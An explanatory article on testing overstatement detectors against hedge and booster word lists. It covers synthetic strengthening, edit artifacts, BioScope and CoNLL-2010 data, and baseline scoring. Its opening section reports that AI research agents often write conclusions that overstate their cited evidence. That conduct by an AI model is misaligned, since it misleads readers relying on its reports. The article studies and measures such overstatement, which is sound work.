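# Testing overstatement detectors against lists of hedge and booster words

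## What is an overstatement detector, and how could it learn only the edits?

An overstatement detector is a program that estimates whether a text claims more than its evidence supports. It typically takes one sentence, such as the conclusion of a medical study, together with the results behind it, and returns a label or a score. A critic is a language model trained on labelled examples to detect overstatement.

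Much of the recent demand for overstatement detectors comes from AI-written reports. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, compared the main conclusions of such reports with the documents the reports cited. An AI judge scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. For all seven systems, on all four sets of questions, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more, the level the researchers treat as materially misleading. The exact rate is uncertain because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores at that level. Some of the faulty conclusions used phrases like "definitively proves". Others generalized a result from one setting to all settings, or combined separately supported findings into an untested conclusion, which can happen without any such phrase.

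### Claim strength and overstatement

Claim strength is how much a sentence asserts, whatever the evidence for it. A sentence can make a stronger claim by expressing more certainty, asserting a cause rather than a link, covering more people or conditions, or reporting a larger effect. A hedge, such as "may" or "suggests", weakens a claim by lowering the writer's commitment to it, and a booster, such as "clearly" or "proves", strengthens it by raising that commitment. A cue is an occurrence of a hedge or booster in a particular sentence. Annotators have marked hedge cues in large collections of text, including BioScope and CoNLL-2010.

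A reader can judge how strong a claim is from the sentence alone. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) describes a four-level scale for causal claims: no stated relationship, a correlation ("X is associated with Y"), a conditional cause ("X might cause Y"), and a plain cause ("X causes Y"). A replication study, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, used seven levels but notes that readers in related work did not consistently distinguish the conditional, ambiguous and associative levels. Merging those levels lowers the measured rate of exaggeration.

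Overstatement is wording that claims more than the available evidence supports. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar definition to research papers. Whether a sentence overstates its claim depends on the evidence, so it can't be determined from the wording alone.

An invented example makes this concrete. Researchers test a migraine drug on 84 adults. The patients who took it had somewhat fewer migraines, but the confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, includes no effect. Here is a cautious conclusion, with two stronger versions of it:

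- Original: "The drug may reduce migraine frequency in adults."
- Edit A: "The drug clearly reduces migraine frequency in adults."
- Edit B: "The drug may reduce migraine frequency in adults and children."

Medical reviewers have conventions for this kind of wording. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* explains that GRADE, a scheme for rating the certainty of evidence, reserves "reduces" for high certainty, "probably reduces" for moderate and "may reduce" for low. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, also bases the wording on the size of the effect. The table that *There is life beyond the statistical significance* reproduces uses "a large reduction" for a large effect with high certainty and "reduces slightly" for a small but important one.

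By these conventions, the original fits a small, inconclusive trial and Edit A does not. The "may" in Edit B probably doesn't cover its guess about children. The trial enrolled none, so its evidence about them is indirect, and GRADE lowers certainty for that. A rater who chose "may reduce" for adults could easily choose "very uncertain" for children.

Suppose now that the evidence were a large, conclusive body of trials in adults. The sentences stay the same and the verdicts move:

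| Sentence | Cue | With the 84-adult trial | With conclusive trials in adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "may" | Sound | Weaker than the evidence allows |
| Edit A | "clearly" | Overstated | Warranted |
| Edit B | "may" | Overstated | Still unsupported for children |

A detector that only looks up hedges and boosters flags Edit A because the edit removes "may" and adds "clearly". It also flags Edit A, wrongly, when the evidence is conclusive. It can't distinguish Edit B from the original, since both contain "may" and no other listed word. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) presents a real word-list checker that also misses changes in scope. The checker compares an AI system's stored notes with the conversation they came from. It can report a dropped hedge, but it has no test for a broadened claim, and each of its reports marks that kind of change "not checked".

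Researchers sometimes use a claim's strength as a proxy for overstatement, mostly because strength is easier to measure. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) defines overclaiming as overstating scope, exclusivity or certainty but, lacking a dedicated metric, uses two proxies for certainty: how confident the wording is, and the model's internal confidence as it writes. Neither proxy compares the claim with evidence. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that confident language does not establish that a claim is overstated, and one of their checks shows how much the verdict depends on what the judge sees. They had an AI judge label each paper's claims using a sheet of the paper's methods and results. Two doctoral students then labelled 40 of the same claims, and agreed with 9 of the judge's 12 "supported" labels and none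 of its 12 "overstated" labels.

### Synthetic strengthening

Training a critic takes many labelled examples, and natural overstatements are scarce and slow to verify. One way round this is to manufacture them. Synthetic strengthening means making training examples by rewriting a sound claim so that it says more than it did:

1. Choose a claim that its evidence supports.
2. Have a person or a language model rewrite it more strongly, for instance by deleting "may", adding "clearly", widening the population or turning a correlation into a cause.
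3. Label the original "sound" and the rewrite "overstated", and attach the same evidence to both.
4. Train the critic to predict the labels.

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceJudge*, used a version of this recipe in a competition on checking AI-written scientific paragraphs. Two of the competition's error types are overstatements: a scope wider than the evidence, and a causal mechanism that the evidence does not support. Their base training set had 14,818 supported sentences but only 543 errors of scope and 251 of cause. To get more errors, they had a language model describe how each known error departed from its evidence, then grouped the descriptions into reusable patterns. Each pattern specified which element of a sentence to change, how to change it, and which sentences it suited. A language model then applied the patterns to supported sentences, one local edit at a time, and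 automatic checks discarded rewrites that changed more than one sentence or failed a length test.

The labels in step 3 are reliable only if the original claim already went as far as its evidence allowed. If a cautious author wrote "may reduce" where the evidence justified "probably reduces", a mild strengthening produces a justified claim with the wrong label. Careful construction limits these errors. When Cai and colleagues audited 100 of their rewrites by hand, they judged 94 clearly valid, and most of the doubtful ones involved broadened scope, the kind of change that Edit B makes.

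### Why anything the rewrite changes predicts the label

The harder problem remains even when every label is correct. Take any feature of a text, such as the presence of the word "clearly". Let $p_1$ be the share of rewritten claims that have the feature and $p_0$ the share of originals that have it. If the training set contains as many rewrites as originals, the probability that a claim with the feature carries the label "overstated" is

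$$\frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_0}.$$

If "clearly" occurs in 30% of the rewrites and 1% of the originals (invented figures), this comes to about 97%. The formula has no term for the evidence or for what the feature means. An unusual comma habit with the same two frequencies would predict the label equally well.

The evidence alone doesn't predict the label, because each trial report appears once with a sound claim and once with an overstated one. A critic needs the evidence only when similar wording has different labels, as when Edit A appears with the small trial and with conclusive trials. The recipe isn't designed to create such cases. Some will occur by chance, when a sound original happens to be emphatic, but if they are rare, ignoring them adds little to the error rate that training reduces.

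An edit artifact is a trace of the rewriting process that predicts the label but isn't what the label means. The word "clearly" does make a claim stronger, so a critic should notice it, but it becomes an artifact when the critic treats the word itself as the overstatement. Other traces are unrelated to strength. *CaseFacts* (2026), which presents a legal fact-checking dataset, reports that its machine-written false claims averaged 212 characters and often contained clauses like "unless X occurs". A model could have picked out the false claims by length or specificity alone, so a language model was used to rewrite them as short general principles.

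A language model's writing style can also reveal which texts were edited. Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Speech*, built a collection of news articles in which people wrote every faithful article and a language model wrote every altered one. To test what their detectors had learned, they had a language model rewrite 290 truthful Russian articles without changing any facts. One detector flagged 35.2% of the human-written originals and all of the rewrites. A second detector, trained on the same data, flagged 22.1% of the originals and 58.6% of the rewrites, compared with 89.3% of articles with planted errors. These detectors looked for altered facts without seeing the source articles, so the figures don't apply directly to overstatement. But the same confound arises whenever people write the originals and a language model writes the strengthened versions. The two detectors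 relied on machine style to very different degrees despite sharing training data, so knowing how someone built a dataset is not enough to tell what a given detector has learned.

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes the best-known cases of such shortcuts in language research. In natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, classifiers given only the second sentence could often produce the right answer. In FEVER, a large fact-checking dataset, models given only the claim were competitive with models that were also given the evidence.

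Rewriting does not always leave a strong trace, though. *MEVER* (2026) created false claims about charts by negating true ones, and a version of its model that saw only the claim scored around 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. *HalluPeer* (2026), a study of errors in peer reviews, trained detectors on errors inserted by one language model and tested them on errors inserted by two others. On the first of three tasks, the scores shifted by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. This is good evidence that the detectors did not rely on one model's style, but weaker evidence that they did not rely on the edits themselves, because all three models followed the same list of error types and the same procedure. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of benchmarks for detecting AI errors, cautions that success on synthetic errors does not necessarily transfer to natural ones.

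### Scoring a critic against a word list

Comparisons between detectors often use five measures. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are overstated. Recall is the share of overstated claims that the detector flags. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high. Correlation applies to graded scores and measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely a detector's scores rise and fall with the reference scores.

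With the invented frequencies above, a rule that flags any claim containing "clearly" would flag 30 of 100 rewrites and one of 100 originals. Its precision would be 97%, its recall 30%, its F1 about 0.46 and its accuracy 64.5%. A longer list of words would catch more of the rewrites.

The mix of test cases matters as much as the choice of measure. *HalluPeer* also reports testing a detector on 1,161 real reviews containing 20 genuine errors. It found all 20, with a false positive rate of 22.1%. If each error was in a separate review, the detector also flagged about 250 reviews without errors, so its precision was near 7%. Its accuracy was then about 78%, compared with 98% for a detector that never flagged anything.

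Averages can also mislead. The pattern-based examples that Cai and colleagues generated raised one model's overall score from 0.812 to 0.840, but F1 fell slightly on the two overstatement labels, from 0.803 to 0.800 for scope and from 0.842 to 0.825 for cause. A few sentences could account for those drops, but the overall improvement clearly came from better detection of other kinds of error.

A word-list baseline is a detector that judges a text only by which listed hedges and boosters it contains. It catches Edit A without access to the trial, but it cannot distinguish Edit B from the original. Testing the baseline and a critic on the same claims shows how much of the critic's score a word lookup could achieve. If the critic scores only slightly higher, it is unclear whether it has learned to judge claim strength or just which words the rewriting tends to add and remove.

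## What do BioScope and CoNLL-2010 contribute to a list of hedge words?

One way to build the list for a word-list baseline is to collect words that annotators have already marked as hedges. Two widely used sources are BioScope, a collection of biomedical texts, and CoNLL-2010, a research competition that took its data from BioScope and Wikipedia. BioScope yields a short list that works well on scientific prose once the most ambiguous words are removed. The Wikipedia data are riskier to use because some of the words marked as hedges strengthen a claim.

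### How annotators marked hedges in BioScope

In *The BioScope corpus*, Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008) marked hedges and negations in radiology reports, biology abstracts and nine full papers. Two linguists marked the texts independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Text type | Documents | Sentences | Sentences with a hedge | Hedge cues | Agreement on cues | Agreement on scope |
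|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 1,954 | 6,383 | 13.4% | 1,189 | 84.0 | 81.9 |
| Abstracts | 1,273 | 11,871 | 17.7% | 2,769 | 79.1 | 76.7 |
| Full papers | 9 | 2,670 | 19.4% | 714 | 77.6 | 62.5 |

The agreement columns treat one linguist's marks as the correct answers and give the other's F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

The linguists marked the smallest unit that expresses the hedge. In "The picture most likely reflects airways disease", they marked only "likely" as the cue. They marked a longer phrase only when none of its words would hedge on its own, as in "raises the question of". This suits a word list because short entries recur more often than long ones. But it discards "most", although "most likely" expresses more confidence than "likely".

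The scope of a hedge is the part of the sentence it applies to, and the linguists marked the largest grammatical unit possible. For a verb like "may", the scope normally runs to the end of the clause. A detector that only checks a word list ignores scope. It would treat the invented sentence "The drug reduces migraine frequency and may improve sleep" as hedged because it contains "may", although the claim about migraine has no hedge. Scope would not help with Edit B, the version of the migraine claim that adds children. Under BioScope's rules, the scope of its "may" includes "adults and children", so even a program that identified every scope correctly couldn't distinguish Edit B from the original.

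Many hedge words also have other uses. "Appear" is a hedge in "the cells appear resistant" but not in "the larvae appear two days late". The most extreme case Vincze and colleagues report is "or". It is a hedge in 98.08% of its uses in radiology reports, where it often separates two possible diagnoses, but in only 8.85% of its uses in abstracts.

Velldal (2011), in *Predicting speculation*, measured how common this ambiguity is in the abstracts and full papers, which contain about 17,600 distinct words, counting "suggest" and "suggests" as one. Only 143 of these words serve as hedge cues, and more than 85% of those also occur as non-hedges. When Velldal held back part of the data, only about 1.5% of the cues in that part were words that had not appeared as cues in the rest. So a list taken from BioScope is nearly complete for this kind of prose, and the main difficulty is deciding which occurrences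 are hedges.

Two experiments on the abstracts and full papers show how much that decision matters:

- Dixit (2026), in *Detecting Speculative Language in Biomedical Texts using Recurrent Neural Tensor Networks*, collected every cue in 70% of the sentences and flagged any remaining sentence that contained one of them. Recall was 98.5% but precision only 46.8%, for an F1 of 63.5.
- Velldal trained a classifier that looked at one word at a time. It behaves much like a list restricted to words that are hedges in most of their uses. Its sentence-level F1 was 88.7 in cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on most of the data and testing on the rest. A classifier that also looked at the neighbouring words scored 91.2.

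The experiments split the sentences differently, so the 25-point difference between the two lists is only approximate. Still, dropping the ambiguous words seems to have helped far more than adding context did. But a list without "or" and "can" misses the sentences in which those words do hedge. The same two words made up about a third of the cues that Velldal's best classifier missed.

### The CoNLL-2010 tasks and scores

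The Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) runs an annual competition, which in 2010 was on hedge detection. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes the data and the results of the 23 teams. Two of the tasks were to classify sentences as certain or uncertain, one using biomedical papers and the other using Wikipedia. The third was to find each hedge in the biomedical papers and mark its scope.

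The CoNLL-2010 organisers used BioScope's abstracts and full papers as biomedical training data, leaving out the radiology reports. They annotated 15 new papers for the test. The Wikipedia data came from paragraphs that Wikipedia editors had tagged for unsupported or non-neutral wording.

| Task | Training sentences | Test sentences | Uncertain test sentences | Best F1 | F1 from marking every sentence uncertain |
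|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical sentences | 14,541 | 5,003 | 790 | 86.4 | 27.3 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 11,111 | 9,634 | 2,234 | 60.2 | 37.6 |
| Biomedical scope | 14,541 | 5,003 | 790 | 57.3 | n/a |

The last column follows from the class sizes. A detector that marks every sentence uncertain has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share $\pi$ of sentences that really are uncertain, so

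$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

For the biomedical test set, $\pi = 790/5{,}003 \approx 0.158$, which gives 0.273. For Wikipedia, $\pi \approx 0.232$, which gives 0.376. The best biomedical system therefore beat this trivial detector by 59 points, while the best Wikipedia system beat it by less than 23. The difference between these margins is larger than the difference between the two systems' raw scores.

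Some teams also submitted the cues they had found. The best F1 for exact cues on the biomedical papers was 81.3, close to the score of a trained linguist. When Vincze and colleagues compared each linguist's cues in BioScope's full papers with the final version, the weaker of the two scored 81.5. The comparison is rough because the papers were different. On Wikipedia, only four teams submitted cues, and the best score was 36.5. The scope score of 57.3 looks low partly because a system got credit only if the cue and both ends of its scope were exactly right.

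The competition gives little indication of how well a word list would have done, because CoNLL's published rules barred hand-made cue lists from the main track. One team entered the sentence tasks under looser restrictions, using hand-written rules and an outside dictionary of cues, and scored 82.6 on the biomedical sentences and 54.9 on Wikipedia. *Predicting speculation* reports that Velldal later ran the list-like classifier on the biomedical test set, where it scored 79.4. The trivial detector scored 27.3 and the winner 86.4, so the list-like classifier closed about 88% of the gap between them and finished seven points below the winner.

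### What the labels leave out

A list can come so close partly because the organisers counted a sentence as uncertain if it contained at least one annotated cue and as certain otherwise. A high score therefore shows that a system can find cues. The labels don't record claim strength, so the score isn't evidence that the cues measure it.

Changing "may reduce" to "probably reduces" strengthens a claim under the GRADE conventions, but both versions are "uncertain" under the CoNLL-2010 rule because each contains a hedge. A sentence with four hedges also gets the same label as a sentence with one.

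Grading commitment seems harder than detecting a cue. In *From Facts to Hypotheses*, Gabryszak, Truong and colleagues had experts label 1,767 biomedical sentences with five levels of commitment, then tested eight language models on them. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, had the best F1 for commitment at 65.3, and GPT-4o scored 60.2. Stronger models may well do better, and a five-way F1 isn't directly comparable with a two-way one. But a score of 86 for finding hedged sentences doesn't imply a similar score for grading how hedged they are.

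The labels also miss caution that writers express without a typical hedge. In *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty*, Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025) argue that BioScope covers only a narrow part of scientific uncertainty. They say it leaves out, for example, a study's limitations, findings that vary, and conclusions that don't generalize. "The trial enrolled no children" limits the migraine claim considerably, but it contains no words that a list of hedges would match.

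A more basic gap, for a baseline meant to catch overstatement, is that the biomedical annotation has no category for boosters such as "clearly" or "proves". A detector with a list drawn only from BioScope could still register that Edit A had lost its "may", but not that "clearly" had been added. If the original had been "The drug reduces migraine frequency", which has no hedge to remove, the detector would miss the addition of "clearly" altogether.

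The detector also cannot treat a missing hedge as a sign of overstatement, because about 82% of the biomedical training sentences contain no hedge, and many of those report methods or established facts. The boosters have to come from another source.

### Weasel words and the direction of a cue

The Wikipedia data might look like that source, because they do contain boosters. The trouble is that the boosters sit in the same category as the hedges. Wikipedia's editors use the term "weasel word" for wording that gives an impression of substance while staying vague or leaving out who holds the opinion. "Some people claim" is a typical case. Farkas and colleagues list several kinds of weasel cue:

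- words of uncertainty, such as "possibly" and "allegedly"
- generalizations, such as "widely" and "traditionally"
- qualifiers and superlatives, such as "best", "excellent" and "legendary"
- words of obviousness, such as "clearly" and "obviously"
- vague quantities, such as "some", "many" and "numerous"
- constructions that hide the source, such as "It is claimed that"

This suits the organisers' purpose of finding sentences that an encyclopedia should rewrite. "Clearly" and "allegedly" can both signal a statement without proper backing. In that respect, weasel cues are closer to overstatement than BioScope's hedges are. But "clearly" strengthens a claim while "allegedly" weakens it, and the label "uncertain" doesn't distinguish them.

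The effect on a baseline is easy to work out. Suppose the baseline scores a sentence by subtracting the number of hedges from the number of boosters, so that a higher score means a stronger claim:

| Sentence | Score with "clearly" as a booster | Score with "clearly" as a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug may reduce migraine frequency." | −1 | −1 |
| "The drug reduces migraine frequency." | 0 | 0 |
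| "The drug clearly reduces migraine frequency." | +1 | −1 |

With "clearly" on the wrong list, the strongest sentence gets the same score as the weakest. Rewriting the first sentence as the third doesn't change the score, and rewriting the second as the third counts as added caution. A critic would then beat the baseline easily because of this mistake in the baseline.

The mistake is still easy to make because recent papers mix boosters in with hedges. *You should probably read this* (Katerenchuk and Levitan, 2024) gives "clearly" as an example of a hedge, following the weasel category. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 134 single-word hedges from a dataset of peer reviews, and the list includes "clearly", "certainly", "undoubtedly" and "surely". Some of these probably came from negated phrases, since the accompanying list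 of longer cues includes "not clearly" and "not surely". By contrast, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists "clearly", "certainly" and "undoubtedly" as boosters. Anyone who merges published hedge lists without reading them will count some boosters as hedges.

Weasel cues are also hard to list because annotators marked the whole noun phrase when it contained a vague quantity, so some cues are as specific as "some of schumann's best choral writing". In *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012) extracted the individual words from the training cues, leaving out very common ones, and got 220 from the biomedical data and 3,740 from Wikipedia. Most of the Wikipedia words, such as "choral", are presumably there only because they appeared in a marked phrase.

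### Scores since 2010

Later scores on the biomedical data are hardly higher than those of the 2010 systems. Velldal's best was 86.6. *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* (2021) reports 86.7 for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on a set about as large as the biomedical training and test data combined. In Dixit's 2026 experiment, which used a different split of BioScope, a neural network that follows a sentence's grammatical structure scored highest, at 88.5. A simple classifier that used only which pairs of adjacent words a sentence contained scored 88.1. This is weak evidence about neural networks in general, because Dixit tested only older designs on a single split, but it fits the view that hedge detection on these texts is mostly a matter of recognizing short, familiar phrases.

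Wikipedia scores have risen more. Katerenchuk and Levitan improved on an earlier best of 67.5, scoring 69.7 with a model that combined words and parts of speech. A simpler model reached 70.2, but they chose it after running all their models on the test set, which tends to inflate the best score. Their model that used only parts of speech, such as "noun" or "adverb", and none of the words scored 55.7, not far below the 60.2 that won in 2010. Grammar therefore accounts for much of what marks a weasel sentence, perhaps because the cues fall into a few grammatical types. A critic could also pick up patterns like that, and comparing it with a word list wouldn't reveal this.

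None of these experiments used a current large language model. Such a model would probably find the cues without much trouble, but the labels limit any model's score. The two linguists agreed on cues in full papers at an F1 of only 77.6, so some of the errors it still made would likely be disputable cases.

### Cue words on unfamiliar text

A baseline for AI-written reports would apply these cues to text unlike either source. Choi and colleagues tried something similar. They wanted to know whether scientists hedge more than journalists when writing about genetically modified crops, so they needed a hedge detector that worked on both. They rebuilt the classifier that had won the Wikipedia task, using only words and short phrases from the annotated cues as features, which makes it similar to a word list.

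They trained it on the biomedical data, the Wikipedia data and both together, then tested it on 153 sentences about the crops, about half from scientific abstracts and half from American newspapers.

| Training data | F1 in cross-validation | Precision on crop debate | Recall on crop debate | F1 on crop debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 87.8 | 54 | 68 | 60 |
| Wikipedia | 69.6 | 38 | 54 | 45 |
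| Both | 72.0 | 21 | 93 | 34 |

Every version lost at least 24 points. Roughly 37 of the 153 sentences were uncertain, so marking all 153 as uncertain would have scored about 39. The classifier with the most cues, trained on both sources, scored lower. It flagged nearly every uncertain sentence but also most of the others, so a longer list does not necessarily make a stronger baseline.

The exact scores are unreliable because there were so few uncertain sentences, but the drop is too large to be chance. The test was, if anything, lenient, because Choi and colleagues kept only sentences on which their two annotators agreed. They then adjusted the settings of the biomedical version on the same 153 sentences, which gave it an unfair advantage. Its F1 rose to 79 on the scientific abstracts but was still only 56 on the newspapers. Hedges from biomedical papers seem to carry over to other scientific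 writing much better than to journalism.

Sentence length contributed to the errors. The sentences that this adjusted version wrongly flagged as uncertain averaged 35 words, and the uncertain ones it missed averaged 22. A longer sentence has more chances to contain a listed word. Synthetic strengthening can change the length of a claim, so a word list's score may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to hedging.

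More capable models had the same difficulty. Britto and Khandelwal (2020), in *Resolving the Scope of Speculation and Negation using Transformer-Based Architectures*, trained three language models to find the cues in BioScope's abstracts. The F1 for cues was between 90 and 94 on other BioScope abstracts, but between 11 and 35 on a collection of reviews. Adding reviews to the training data brought BERT to 92 on abstracts and 90 on reviews, although XLNet reached only 64 on reviews. Much of the failure therefore came from a lack of examples of how reviewers hedge. Anyone who plans to use BioScope's words in a baseline for AI-written reports should first check how those words are used in a sample of such reports.

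## How is a fair word-list baseline built?

BioScope's cues can supply the hedges for a baseline, but the boosters have to come from elsewhere. Once both lists exist, the procedure has four steps:

1. Merge the lists of hedges and boosters without consulting the edited claims.
2. Find every listed word or phrase in each claim.
3. Turn the matches into a score.
4. Choose a threshold on the training data, then flag the test claims that score above it.

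The critic and the word list have to be tested on the same claims under the same conditions. Picking the stronger of two versions of a claim is easier than judging one version alone, so the comparison is unfair if only one detector is given both.

### Assembling the lists

Linguists have compiled lists of hedges and boosters. Hyland's *Metadiscourse* (2005) examines the wording that writers use to guide readers and convey an attitude, and lists the items in an appendix. Boosters in this tradition include verbs as well as adverbs. Dobakhti gives "definitely", "sure" and "demonstrate" as examples.

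A second set comes from *A Lexicon-Based Approach for Detecting Hedges in Informal Text* (Islam, Xiao and Mercer, LREC 2020), which lists 76 hedges, a set of boosters, and discourse markers such as "well", "I mean" and "however". Its texts were interviews with survivors of the Rwandan genocide, who may say "well" to delay answering a hard question. In a scientific claim, "however" usually just marks a contrast, so a baseline for such claims should omit the discourse markers.

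Hedge lists contain enough misplaced entries to need a systematic check. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) combined a list from an earlier study with one from CoNLL-2010 to study how doctors edit notes drafted by AI. Three reviewers labelled the 536 merged terms and judged that 386 indicated uncertainty, while the other 28% indicated either certainty (46 terms) or neither (104 terms).

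Some words hedge only in certain kinds of text. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, which measures how confidently AI models explain their moral verdicts, considers "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges but omits all three from its final list, because a manual review of 200 occurrences found no true hedges, mostly statements like "Your reaction is reasonable". The final list also omits "should", which usually expresses an obligation. Islam and colleagues count "should" as a hedge except in phrases like "should have been". In *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025) merged Islam and colleagues' list with two others, and their program marked "believe" and "should", twice each, as hedges in an argument whose writer flatly rejects compulsory flu vaccination. A merged list therefore needs testing on a sample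 of the training claims before use.

Published lists also contain many more hedges than boosters. The table includes the lists Chen (2026) used in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, a study of interviews with four public commentators. Chen tried both a new list and Hyland's.

| List | Hedges | Boosters | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyland, as used by Chen | 98 | 62 | Academic writing |
| Zhou and colleagues | 386 | 46 | Clinical notes |
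| Chen's own | 14 | 13 | Interviews on economics and politics |
| *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* | 12 | 7 | AI explanations of moral verdicts |

This may be partly because boosters are rarer in scientific prose. In *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, Shao and Sourati (2025) labelled 949 sentences from life-science papers by hand, marking 237 as uncertain and only 50 as certain. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used a language model to assess thousands of articles from eight journals. The model classed nearly all articles in most of the journals as using hedges, and boosters as less common in all eight. Thelwall did not check these judgments against human ones, but they agree with Shao and Sourati's results. Synthetic strengthening reverses this balance by adding boosters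 on purpose, so the edits rely heavily on the words that the lists cover worst.

One way to fill the gap is the method Chen, Song and Heo (2017) used in *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words*. They started with a small handmade list of uncertainty words, had a program propose others with similar meanings, and asked two judges to accept or reject the proposals. The same method should work for boosters. The judges are essential because these programs often treat opposites, such as "likely" and "unlikely", as similar.

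The instructions given to AI judges are another source of candidate words. Liao and colleagues told their judge that a claim may be overstated if it says "consistently", "significantly", "exactly" or "always" and the results don't support that wording. "Significantly" needs care because it often refers only to a statistical test. Using such a judge to label the test set also risks circularity, since a list containing those four words may agree with the labels partly because the judge was looking for the same words.

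### Matching words

Matching should ignore capitalization and respect word boundaries, so that the "may" in "maybe" doesn't count as a separate hedge. It also has to cover inflected forms. A baseline that lists "prove" but not "proves" or "proven" will needlessly miss many boosters.

Matching the start of a word to catch its inflected forms can also catch unintended words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* accepts any word that begins with "appear", which covers "appears" and "appeared" but also "appearance". Accepting any word that begins with "prov" would count "provide" as a booster. For a list of a few hundred words, writing out the inflected forms is safer.

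### A ladder of baselines

The simplest baseline records only whether a claim contains any listed cue. It would detect an edit that deleted "may" without replacing it. But it gives the same result for the original migraine claim ("The drug may reduce migraine frequency in adults"), Edit A (with "clearly reduces") and Edit B (with "adults and children"), because all three contain a cue.

Subtracting hedges from boosters takes account of direction. If a claim contains $B$ boosters, $H$ hedges and $n$ words, its score is either the raw count or the count per word:

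$$S_{\text{count}} = B - H, \qquad S_{\text{rate}} = \frac{B - H}{n}.$$

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* uses the second formula, multiplied by 100, and subtracts the original text's score from the altered text's score. Edit A raises the raw-count score from −1 to +1.

Both formulas treat every hedge as equally strong, so replacing one hedge with another doesn't change the score. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the most common swap between listed terms was from "likely" to "possibly", which doctors made 71 times. This clearly weakens a statement, but neither formula detects it. They also don't detect a change from "may reduce" to "probably reduces".

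A third baseline gives each listed cue its own weight. Logistic regression, a standard method for this, estimates the probability that a claim is overstated as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + \sum_c w_c x_c,$$

where $x_c$ is the number of times cue $c$ occurs, $w_c$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. The program chooses the weights that best predict the training labels. If edits usually turn "may" into "probably", then "may" gets a negative weight and "probably" a positive one. This also repairs the mistake of listing "clearly" as a hedge, because the weights no longer depend on which list a word came from.

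The fourth baseline is a bag of words. It uses the same formula but gives a weight to every word in the training claims, listed or not, and ignores word order.

The table shows which edits each baseline can register if it uses raw counts and neither "formally" nor "prove" is on the list. "Learnable" means that the baseline can register the edit if similar edits are common enough in training.

| Baseline | Deletes "may" | "may" to "clearly" | "may" to "probably" | Adds "formally prove" | Adds "and children" |
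|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed cue | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Boosters minus hedges | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weight per listed cue | Learnable | Learnable | Learnable | No | No |
| Bag of all words | Learnable | Learnable | Learnable | Learnable | Learnable |

The first two baselines use the edits only to set a threshold. With an outside list, they measure only how far the edits rely on standard hedging vocabulary. Suppose a language model strengthens claims about algorithms by replacing "we argue" with "we formally prove". The seven boosters in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* are all adverbs like "clearly" and "certainly", so a baseline built on them would miss the change. The new phrase could still predict the label almost every time, and a bag-of-words model would soon learn it. A low score for an outside list therefore doesn't rule out a lexical artifact, meaning an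 edit artifact made up of particular words.

The bag of words has the opposite weakness. If the rewriter often adds "children" to conclusions from studies of adults, that word gets a high weight. The baseline then flags Edit B, but it also flags a sound conclusion from a trial that did enrol children. Its score shows how well word choice predicts the label, and many of the predictive words may have nothing to do with certainty.

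Weights trained on edits reflect the editor's habits, while weights from human ratings reflect how strong readers think a word is. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes something close to human ratings. Its list of expressions runs from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt", each with a spread of confidence ratings that a language model supplied, using human ratings of some expressions as a guide. If human-based weights do nearly as well as weights trained on the edits, the edits probably changed strength in ways that readers would recognize. If they do much worse, the editor's habits matter more.

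Even a good weight is only an average over a word's uses. In *Hype or not?*, Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025) had three researchers judge whether adjectives in grant applications were promotional. They judged all 50 uses of "groundbreaking" promotional, but only 18 of 49 uses of "novel" and 17 of 50 uses of "first". A detector that always treated "novel" as promotional would be wrong about 31 of those 49 uses, and one that never did would be wrong about 18. A single weight for "novel" can't reduce the errors below 18 unless other words in the sentence change the score. Promotion is not the same as certainty, but boosters present a similar problem.

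### Sentence length

Dividing by the number of words looks like an obvious refinement, since longer texts have more room for cues. On single claims it causes a problem of its own:

| Sentence | Words | Boosters minus hedges | Score per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "The drug may reduce migraine frequency in adults." | 8 | −1 | −1/8 = −0.125 |
| Edit A: "The drug clearly reduces migraine frequency in adults." | 8 | +1 | +1/8 = +0.125 |
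| Edit B: "The drug may reduce migraine frequency in adults and children." | 10 | −1 | −1/10 = −0.100 |

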